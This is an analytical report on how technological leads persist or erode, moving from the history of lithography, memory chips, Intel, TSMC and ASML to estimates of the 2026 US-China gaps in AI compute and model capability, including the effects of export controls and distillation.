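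A firm with better engineers or more money may start every generation ahead, and Irwin and Klenow's method mostly treats such a head start as a fixed trait of the firm. Their result therefore doesn't rule out one firm leading for many generations because of advantages other than having made the most chips.

### Lithography, where experience misled the leaders

Experience stopped helping makers of lithography machines and sometimes misled them. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied aligners, which line up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. They collected costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986, interviewed more than a hundred people, and found that the leader changed with every generation of aligner.

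| Generation | Leader and its share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, under 1% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are based on cumulative sales up to 1986, when all these machines were still being sold, so Nikon's figure was the most likely to change afterwards.

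In nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new generation. Each new machine used much the same components as the last, but the components had to work together differently, which Henderson and Clark call an architectural innovation. They argue that once a design settles, a company stops thinking about how the components fit together. It sets up a team for each component, the teams learn which questions to ask each other, and engineers learn which complaints they can ignore. These habits save time while the connections between components stay the same, but make it harder to notice problems when those connections change.

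Kasper Instruments is their main example. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. That year it added a proximity mode, which leaves a small gap between the two so that they do not damage each other. The mechanism that sets the gap hardly matters in a contact aligner, because mask and wafer touch during exposure. In a proximity aligner it has to hold them parallel at a precise distance, and its accuracy depends on the rest of the machine. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly. When customers complained, its engineers blamed errors in wafer processing, the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. They examined Canon's much better machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

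GCA at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. Even after it recognised the threat, it struggled to respond because it had organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for the connections between components, which Nikon had improved. Perkin-Elmer's engineers accurately forecast the progress of individual components but missed what better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would achieve together.

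Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other things went wrong, including rapid changes of management at Kasper. They also began the study to explore an idea Clark had formed while studying other industries, so it is not a neutral test of that idea.

Economists had a simpler explanation, that established firms were reluctant to replace their own profits. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) examined both explanations with data from the same industry. Established firms put more money than newcomers into small improvements, as the economic theory predicts. But their research on radical innovations was also significantly less productive than the newcomers', so spending more would not have been enough to keep them ahead. In the pass-through formula, their experience acted as a stage factor below 1.

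### Memory leadership from America to Japan to Korea

Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, describe a pattern in which a latecomer enters an industry, gradually catches up, takes the lead and later falls behind a newer latecomer. Overtaking usually happens when a "window of opportunity" opens, such as a new technology, a shift in demand or a change in government policy, and the latecomer responds to it better than the leader. They compared six industries and counted eleven changes of leader, two cases in which the leader held on and one in which an old leader returned. They were looking for industries where leadership had changed, so these counts don't show how often leaders lose in general.

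In memory chips, the shift in leadership from the United States to Japan is dated to 1982, and the shift from Japan to South Korea to 1993. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains how each happened. Japanese firms spent years chasing the current American chip, but each time they came close, American firms moved on to the next one. In the late 1970s, the Japanese firms began developing two generations at once, the 16K and the 64K, and concentrated on manufacturing quality. In 1980, Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers and found that the best American firm's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese firm's.

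Japanese firms also invested a larger share of their sales in plant and equipment, 17.8% from 1973 to 1978 against 12% for American firms. They belonged to large industrial groups that could support the chip business through a bad year, whereas most American memory makers sold little besides chips. It is less certain that Japanese chips cost less to make. Shin says Japanese firms won on both cost and quality, but Irwin and Klenow found no evidence that they had lower costs as a group.

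Samsung followed the Japanese example a decade later and took more risk. It developed the 4M and 16M DRAM chips almost simultaneously and moved early to 8-inch wafers. Equipment for these wafers cost 1.4 times as much as equipment for 6-inch wafers and produced 1.8 times the output. Because the industry was in recession, equipment makers gave Samsung discounts that cut the cost ratio to 1.2, so its investment per unit of output was a third lower than with 6-inch equipment. Samsung also chose to stack memory cells above the chip's surface, while the two biggest DRAM makers, Toshiba and NEC, dug them into the silicon. Both later had to switch to stacking, which delayed them.

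American trade policy helped Samsung by accident. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan set a floor under DRAM prices to protect American producers. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for 64K and 256K chips it had the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese firms' costs. Prices stopped falling, which gave Korean firms time to recover their investments. Samsung's memory business still lost money for its first seven years and might have closed without help from the rest of the Samsung group. In the patent-race models, a follower facing such losses quits, but Samsung could stay because its owners were willing to wait for profits.

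Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest memory maker in 1993, and then kept its lead. Shin gives several reasons. Samsung kept investing, and its annual DRAM spending rose from 2.8 times the average of the four main Japanese producers in 1988 to 1991 to 4.7 times in 1993 to 2000. Its designers and production engineers worked together at one site, which limited the loss of knowledge between development and production. It also used techniques from future chips to make current ones smaller and cheaper, whereas Irwin and Klenow had looked for experience that carried forward from old chips to new ones. Samsung's first 16M chip, in 1991, measured 127 square millimetres, and by the end of 1995 it was making one of 60 with methods developed for the 256M chip.

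The market changed in Samsung's favour as well. Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, could be made on production lines that had become outdated for DRAM. The number of technical standards for a DRAM chip rose from about 10 in the early 1990s to about 330 for one later type, and the market leader had the most influence over them. Much of Shin's evidence comes from Samsung's records and officials, so it may overstate the role of the company's methods.

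Samsung eventually lost its lead in DRAM to another Korean firm, SK Hynix, which had adopted Samsung's production system after hiring one of its senior engineers in 2001. SK Hynix later led in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI processors. In the first quarter of 2025 it overtook Samsung with 36% of DRAM revenue and 70% of the high-bandwidth market, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025). *Thanks, Nvidia* reports that Samsung's DRAM share fell from 48% in 2016 to 32.7% in the first half of 2025. By the third quarter SK Hynix was only slightly ahead, with 34% to Samsung's 33%, according to Lapedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. High-bandwidth memory, which barely mattered ten years earlier, had ended Samsung's lead of more than thirty years, though South Korea remained ahead of other countries.

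### Intel and TSMC

In 2015, more than forty years after it created the microprocessor, Intel could still be cited by Shin as a leader that nobody had displaced. Intel designed and manufactured its own chips, while Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactured other companies' designs and was well behind at the start of the 2010s. In 2012 Intel began selling processors with FinFETs, which are upright, fin-shaped transistors that waste less current. TSMC reached volume production of them about three years later.

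Intel lost this lead within two generations. It had planned its "10-nanometre" process for about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019, whereas TSMC reached volume production of its comparable "7-nanometre" process in 2018. In 2020 Intel admitted that yields on its next process were a year behind plan. That year Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Mac computers with chips that it designs and TSMC makes.

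Intel had tried to do too much in one step, aiming to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area with several new techniques and materials at once, and it could not get enough working chips. TSMC took smaller steps. It also had a better source of experience in smartphone companies, which designed their own processors and needed someone to manufacture them. Phones sold in far larger numbers than personal computers, and their makers wanted a new chip every year. In Lee and Malerba's terms, this was a demand window, and TSMC was better placed to use it. Intel's designers were also tied to its own factories, so delays in a new manufacturing process also delayed its products, while a designer such as AMD could move its orders to TSMC.

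### Why ASML's lead has lasted

Nikon and Canon dominated lithography until about the mid-1990s, when ASML began to gain on them rapidly. The economist Hiroyuki Chuma attributes this to how ASML handled machines that were becoming too complex for one company to master. Nikon and Canon developed much of their technology in-house, while ASML bought major parts from specialists, including lenses from the German company Zeiss, and concentrated on making the parts work together. Kasper and GCA had lacked the knowledge of how to do this.

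ASML led the lithography market before the switch to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it is now the only company that sells EUV machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the previous technology. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The switch to EUV was a far bigger change than any that Henderson and Clark studied.

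Cost is part of the reason. Developing EUV machines took about two decades and billions of euros, and only a handful of chipmakers buy them. A second supplier would have to spend a similar sum to share a small market with an experienced rival. This resembles the patent races in which the follower quits. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV but never brought a machine to market.

ASML shared the cost with others. American national laboratories did much of the early research with a group of chipmakers led by Intel, and ASML gained access to it while Nikon did not. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and to put about €1.4 billion into its research. ASML bought one key supplier, Cymer, which developed the light source, in 2013, and later took a 24.9% stake in another, the Zeiss business that makes the mirrors. A competitor would need to design a machine and also find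 or build equivalents of these suppliers.

Much of the know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. ASML's engineers work in customers' factories, where they learn how the machines fail and how to keep them running. A rival could take a machine apart and still lack this knowledge, and could not gain the experience without customers of its own.

Of the chipmakers that helped pay for EUV, Intel invested the most, but TSMC and Samsung were the first to use the machines in volume production. ASML sold to all of them, so its lead gave no single customer a lasting advantage.

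### What decides whether a lead survives

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether a leader will keep its lead. Small changes to aligners ruined several leaders, while the much larger change to EUV left ASML stronger. It matters more whether the leader's knowledge is still useful and whether its engineers notice when it is not. Kasper's engineers failed to notice because the change looked familiar, whereas EUV was clearly not a routine improvement.

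Access to tools also made a great difference. South Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, when it was already a major DRAM producer. Equipment makers sold to newcomers and leaders alike, so Samsung could buy the latest machines and compete on how well it used them. A company trying to build a rival EUV machine can't buy the tools and parts it needs in the same way. Export controls are meant to create a similar barrier for chipmakers.

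Followers also need somebody to pay for years of losses. Japanese and Korean industrial groups did this in memory chips, where a successful entrant could hope to sell worldwide. The same investment in EUV lithography would have much poorer prospects.

Leaders also contributed to their own defeats. Japanese memory makers turned to custom chips because they expected DRAM to become an unprofitable commodity, which gave Samsung an opening. Samsung then kept investing through downturns while others cut back. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) built a simulation in which a change of leader depends on similar factors: how disruptive a new technology is, how attached the leader is to the old one and how quickly latecomers adopt the new one. The simulation can reproduce both changes of leader and long periods of leadership, but they designed it to match known cases, so it does not independently test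 whether these factors explain them.

Judged by these conditions, AI models resemble memory chips in the 1980s more than EUV machines. New generations arrive often, developers learn a lot from each other's products, and a newcomer can buy or rent much of what it needs. Models could become more like EUV machines if training became so expensive that only a few developers could afford it, or if governments and suppliers cut followers off from compute.

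## Measured gaps today in chips and models

In late 2026 the United States had roughly seven to ten times as much AI compute as China, while the best Chinese models were about four to nine months behind the best American ones. These gaps give a first estimate of how much of a lead in chips carries over to models. Many of the figures come from one research group, Epoch AI, and they rest on indirect evidence because nobody publishes a full count of who owns which chips.

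### Counting the world's chips

Customs records show roughly where new AI chips go, because nearly all advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the finished silicon beside its memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports, includes an open database that combines these records with estimates of domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gave the results as of October. The United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what came onto the market in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the compute but 18% of the chips, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

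To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method, which comes from Epoch AI. The unit leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, so it measures a chip's theoretical performance.

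Other recent estimates of the American lead are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November commentary in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts it at about seven to one. The estimates may draw partly on the same data, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

Some published ratios are much smaller. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that the United States had 46% of global computing capacity and China 21%, according to a Global Times report by Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. "Computing capacity" can include ordinary servers, which would explain much of why this ratio is smaller. The ratio is similar for data-centre power capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure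 Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, and noted that published estimates for China differed 15-fold. But many data centres do no AI work, and AI chips differ greatly in how much they compute per watt.

Trade data count a chip in the country that hosts it, even if a Chinese company rents it from abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, forecasts Chinese use of foreign cloud services at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November 2026 American rule on remote access. A million H100e is slightly more than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce in 2026, so the gap in usable compute is narrower than the trade data suggest.

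Ownership figures have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies run data centres in many countries and rent capacity to foreign customers. The data also leave out some other owners.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Trade data also cannot show what China would have if it had to rely on its own chips, and the best guide to that is Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, because official Nvidia exports to China paused after Washington tightened its controls. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia sells about 25 times as much compute worldwide as Huawei makes. The figures below are central estimates from the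 full report by Epoch AI, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5.6 |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Compute in 2026 (H100e) | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |
| Compute per chip in 2026 (H100e) | 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips, but each of its chips is much less powerful. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, so by this measure Huawei is about four years behind. Epoch AI expects the gap in specified performance between the two companies' best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027.

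Huawei compares better on other measures. If an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a model can generate an answer. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable product, and plans to link 8,192. At that size, however, distant chips have to share slower connections.

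Software widens the gap in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese developers who keep using Ascend chips may find and fix such problems over time, as Nvidia's customers did with its chips.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the supply of memory, the scarcest component. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects in 2026, 750,000 are a version with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in bulk, and 430,000 are an older design that uses Korean memory, mostly from a stockpile. Another 240,000 use advanced Chinese memory and 80,000 use smuggled memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It looked for unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed the excess came from smuggling, and converted it into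 memory at $15 per gigabyte. The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's error range, Huawei makes only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

### High-bandwidth memory and lithography

Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on domestic memory makers and smugglers. The leading Chinese producer, CXMT, is about two generations behind the frontier but expanding fast. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

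If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI breaks the gap down as the product of two factors.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

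On these forecasts, Huawei gets much more HBM and narrows the gap in memory, but it falls further behind in compute per gigabyte because Nvidia's processors improve so quickly. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

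Processors improve more slowly in China mainly because of lithography. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC therefore uses older machines and exposes each layer several times to print fine patterns, which is slower, costs more and risks more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, because it does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

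Huawei could make up for low transistor density with larger chips, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone-sized chips working, only about 12% of chips six times as large would work. Huawei also plans to stack layers of transistors, which would raise density without better lithography. It will try this in phones first and in AI chips only in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser layers in 2028. These forecasts rely on company roadmaps, and a Chinese breakthrough in lithography or a delay at Nvidia would change them.

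### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images provide a separate check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of a building's rooftop cooling units show how much power it can use. The four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower, or coloured ghosting from moving fans in the images, showed that three of the four were running.

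Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, or 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which tracks the site, allows for partly empty racks and puts the power in use at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* does the same for the world's largest AI data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX's AI business owns.

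| August 2026 | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 |
| Compute per megawatt (H100e) | about 480 | about 1,180 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 thus has 5.6 times the power and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, but its less efficient chips offset part of that advantage. This lower efficiency also helps explain why the national gap is wider in compute than in power. If American data centres have 2.3 times the power capacity of Chinese ones and get 2.5 times as much compute from each watt, the compute gap is nearly six to one, close to the seven to one in the trade data. This is a crude check, since it treats every Chinese chip as a Huawei chip and assumes that both countries use the same share of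 their data centres for AI.

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so Colossus 2 could be 8 to 31 times as large, a wide gap even at the low end. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap in time is about two years. Epoch AI found that the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100e, and that the record has since doubled every seven months. A fourteen-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months at that pace. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, while Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million in early 2027.

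Site size is an imperfect guide to the models a country can train. Developers can split a training run between sites, and several companies share Colossus 2, including Anthropic, which rents capacity there.

### How far behind the models are

Models have no equivalent of the H100e, so analysts build a scale from test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

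Epoch AI converts the gap from points to months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding when an American model first beat it by more than one point. The time since then is the lag, which averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The shortest lag was four months.

The lag has since shortened. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with the best closed ones, and found that the open ones have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. One of the best Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level the American model Gemini 3 Pro had clearly passed five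 months earlier.

Small changes in the scores greatly change the estimated lag. Epoch AI first gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, 144.6 points, then 146.5 in a later version of its table. The Chinese lag on that day was about seven and a half months with the earlier scores and about four with the later ones. The error margin for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 points, which corresponds to a lag of zero to eight months even if the American scores are exact.

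A lag measured in months can also shrink because the frontier is moving faster. The best American score rose by about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 1.1 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At the faster pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months instead of ten. Chinese developers may therefore have gained less ground than the shorter lag suggests.

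The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them private, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July 2026, British and American government testers also examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. Testing a single skill is different from averaging over many, because a model could be months behind overall and still be capable enough to be dangerous in one field.

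The smallest gap comes from public votes. On the Arena website, people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one there by 2.7% in March 2026, according to the first chapter of Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by *US vs China*, a website that collects figures on the competition.

The 2.7% lead means little on its own because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters. The top scores are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of the votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but the expected share of votes would stay the same.

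Assessments of the gap between American and Chinese models from autumn 2026 are mostly judgements. Wang's commentary, which also estimated compute, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Everlyn and colleagues wrote in September that China "sits at the frontier of the global model race", citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Neither claim is a test result, and a strong new model from either country can quickly change the gap.

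### Why the gauges disagree

Public tests can overstate a model's ability because their questions are on the internet, so developers may train on them by accident or tune a model to do well on them. Private questions make this much harder, and a model that does noticeably worse on them has probably learned the public tests in addition to the skill. CAISI's use of private tests may partly explain why it found a longer lag, but only two of its nine tests were private, and it also examined a different model with a different mix of tasks.

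Arena voters mostly judge everyday requests, for which the second-best model is often good enough. They may also prefer a friendlier or better-organised answer to a more accurate one. If only one of two models can finish a day-long programming task, the difference will hardly affect the votes. Two models can therefore be almost level on Arena and months apart on hard benchmarks.

The comparison also depends on cost. Developers and testers often run models at their highest effort settings, which is a sensible way to find out what the best model can do but makes the models slower and more expensive. A company with millions of routine requests cares more about what it gets for a dollar, and Chinese companies compete hard on price, so a model half a year behind in ability can still be the better purchase.

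All of these measures also leave out models that developers have not released. If an American company uses a model internally for six months before release while its Chinese rival releases at once, a measured lag of seven months means the real lag is thirteen. Unreleased models matter most for research, because developers can use them to build the next generation before anyone else has access.

### From a chip lead to a model lead

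The pass-through formula needs both leads as ratios, so the model lag has to become a ratio first. A suitable quantity is effective compute, the amount of hardware in a training run multiplied by how much better algorithms get out of each unit. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, for instance because training runs use four times as much hardware and algorithms become three times as efficient. A seven-month lag is then a ratio of 12^(7/12), or about 4.3. Set against a tenfold lead in chips, this gives

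β = ln 4.3 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.63

if nothing else differs between the two sides. A tenfold lead in compute becomes a lead of about four to one in models.

Recent growth in hardware is somewhat slower. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The amount sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), so growth in the total should slow towards that rate. Training runs need not grow at the same pace as the world's stock of chips, but these are the best recent rates available. If algorithms still triple in efficiency each year, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year at the higher rate and 7.5-fold at the lower one, and β falls to 0.58 or 0.51. With hardware growth alone, β would be only 0.30, but better algorithms also separate today's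 models from last year's.

At tenfold annual growth, a tenfold chip gap equals one year of growth, so β is the model lag in years. The table gives β for other combinations.

| Lead in compute | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (national totals, trade data) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 14 to 1 (largest sites) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
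| 25 to 1 (Nvidia and Huawei output) | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Every value is below 1, so a lead shrinks between chips and models under all these assumptions, though by very different amounts. The bottom row is the least relevant because Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips. With Wu's figures of 46% and 21%, β would be about 1.7 at a seven-month lag, and the lead would appear to grow. That result depends on counting all computing capacity as AI compute. A hidden lag of thirteen months would also raise β above 1 in the first two rows.

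The link between compute and index scores is even weaker for training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Yet Grok 4 is less than two points ahead on the index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the comparison is extreme because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute. In a more typical case, OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5 is 3.5 points ahead.

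The trend over time doesn't fit a constant β either. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, which should have lengthened the model lag, but the measured lag got shorter. Some of the shortening comes from the faster frontier and from noise in the scores. The rest suggests that the stage factors have moved in China's favour, through better algorithms, distillation or rented foreign chips.

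A tenfold American chip lead and a seven-month Chinese lag fit either a β of 0.58 with neutral factors or a β of 1 with factors that cut the American lead by about 60%. If the United States halved China's compute, the lag would grow to about 9 months under the first explanation and to between 10 and 11 months under the second. That difference of about a month and a half is smaller than the change Epoch AI's revision made to the estimated lag in a single day.

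## What happened when access to chips and model outputs was restricted

America's tenfold lead over China in compute and seven-month lead in models fit two explanations. Compute may matter only moderately for the quality of a model, or it may matter a great deal while Chinese developers make up for the shortage in other ways, such as distillation. Restricting access to chips or distillation can help separate the two explanations by showing how Chinese models fare with less of either. The two natural experiments here are American export controls on chips, which date from October 2022, and the efforts of American AI companies to stop rivals from distilling their models. Both are messy, because officials kept changing the rules, Chinese companies stockpiled chips before some rules took effect, and nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the restrictions.

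### How a laboratory with a tenth of the compute stays close

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines three ways a laboratory in their position could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying other laboratories' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. If both double their efficiency, the richer one keeps the same proportional advantage.

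A shortage of compute may encourage invention, because a company with a small training run loses less if an untried method fails. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several notable efficient methods. But most of a developer's compute goes into experiments, so a shortage also slows the search for new methods. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), bring larger gains as training runs grow, which helps developers with more compute. Richer laboratories also pay better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and concludes that the leader probably has the advantage in invention. That list is short,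 though, and much of it dates from before Chinese laboratories were serious competitors.

AI developers clearly copy one another's models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, and some used several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, very speculatively, that training o1 took ten times as many.

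Even so, a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spent more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying gave them complete training methods. Richer laboratories can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap.

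### What distillation can transfer

Epoch AI finds the third route the most promising. Its main evidence is a set of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. To reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, these models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones. On MATH, which consists of competition-style problems, they needed at least a hundred times less. The table compares them with R1 and counts only active parameters, because R1 uses only part of its parameters for each request. AIME is a harder mathematics competition.

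| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, about a fifth of its teacher's size, keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 70% of its score on AIME. The smallest model still does well on MATH but answers barely a third of GPQA questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would get a quarter right. Distillation therefore looks far more effective on easy tests than on hard ones.

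Evidence from broader tests is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling many facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

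That guess affects which of the two explanations for the short model lag is more plausible. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year and that a compute lead carries over fully to models (β = 1). A tenfold compute gap then means a lag of twelve months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the gap shrinks to 3.3 to 1 and the lag to about six months. If it makes compute go five times as far, the lag falls below four months. Testers have measured lags of roughly four to nine months, so β could be close to 1 and distillation could be shortening the lag. In that case, ending distillation completely should push the lag towards a year. If β is nearer 0.6 and distillation adds little, the lag should hardly change.

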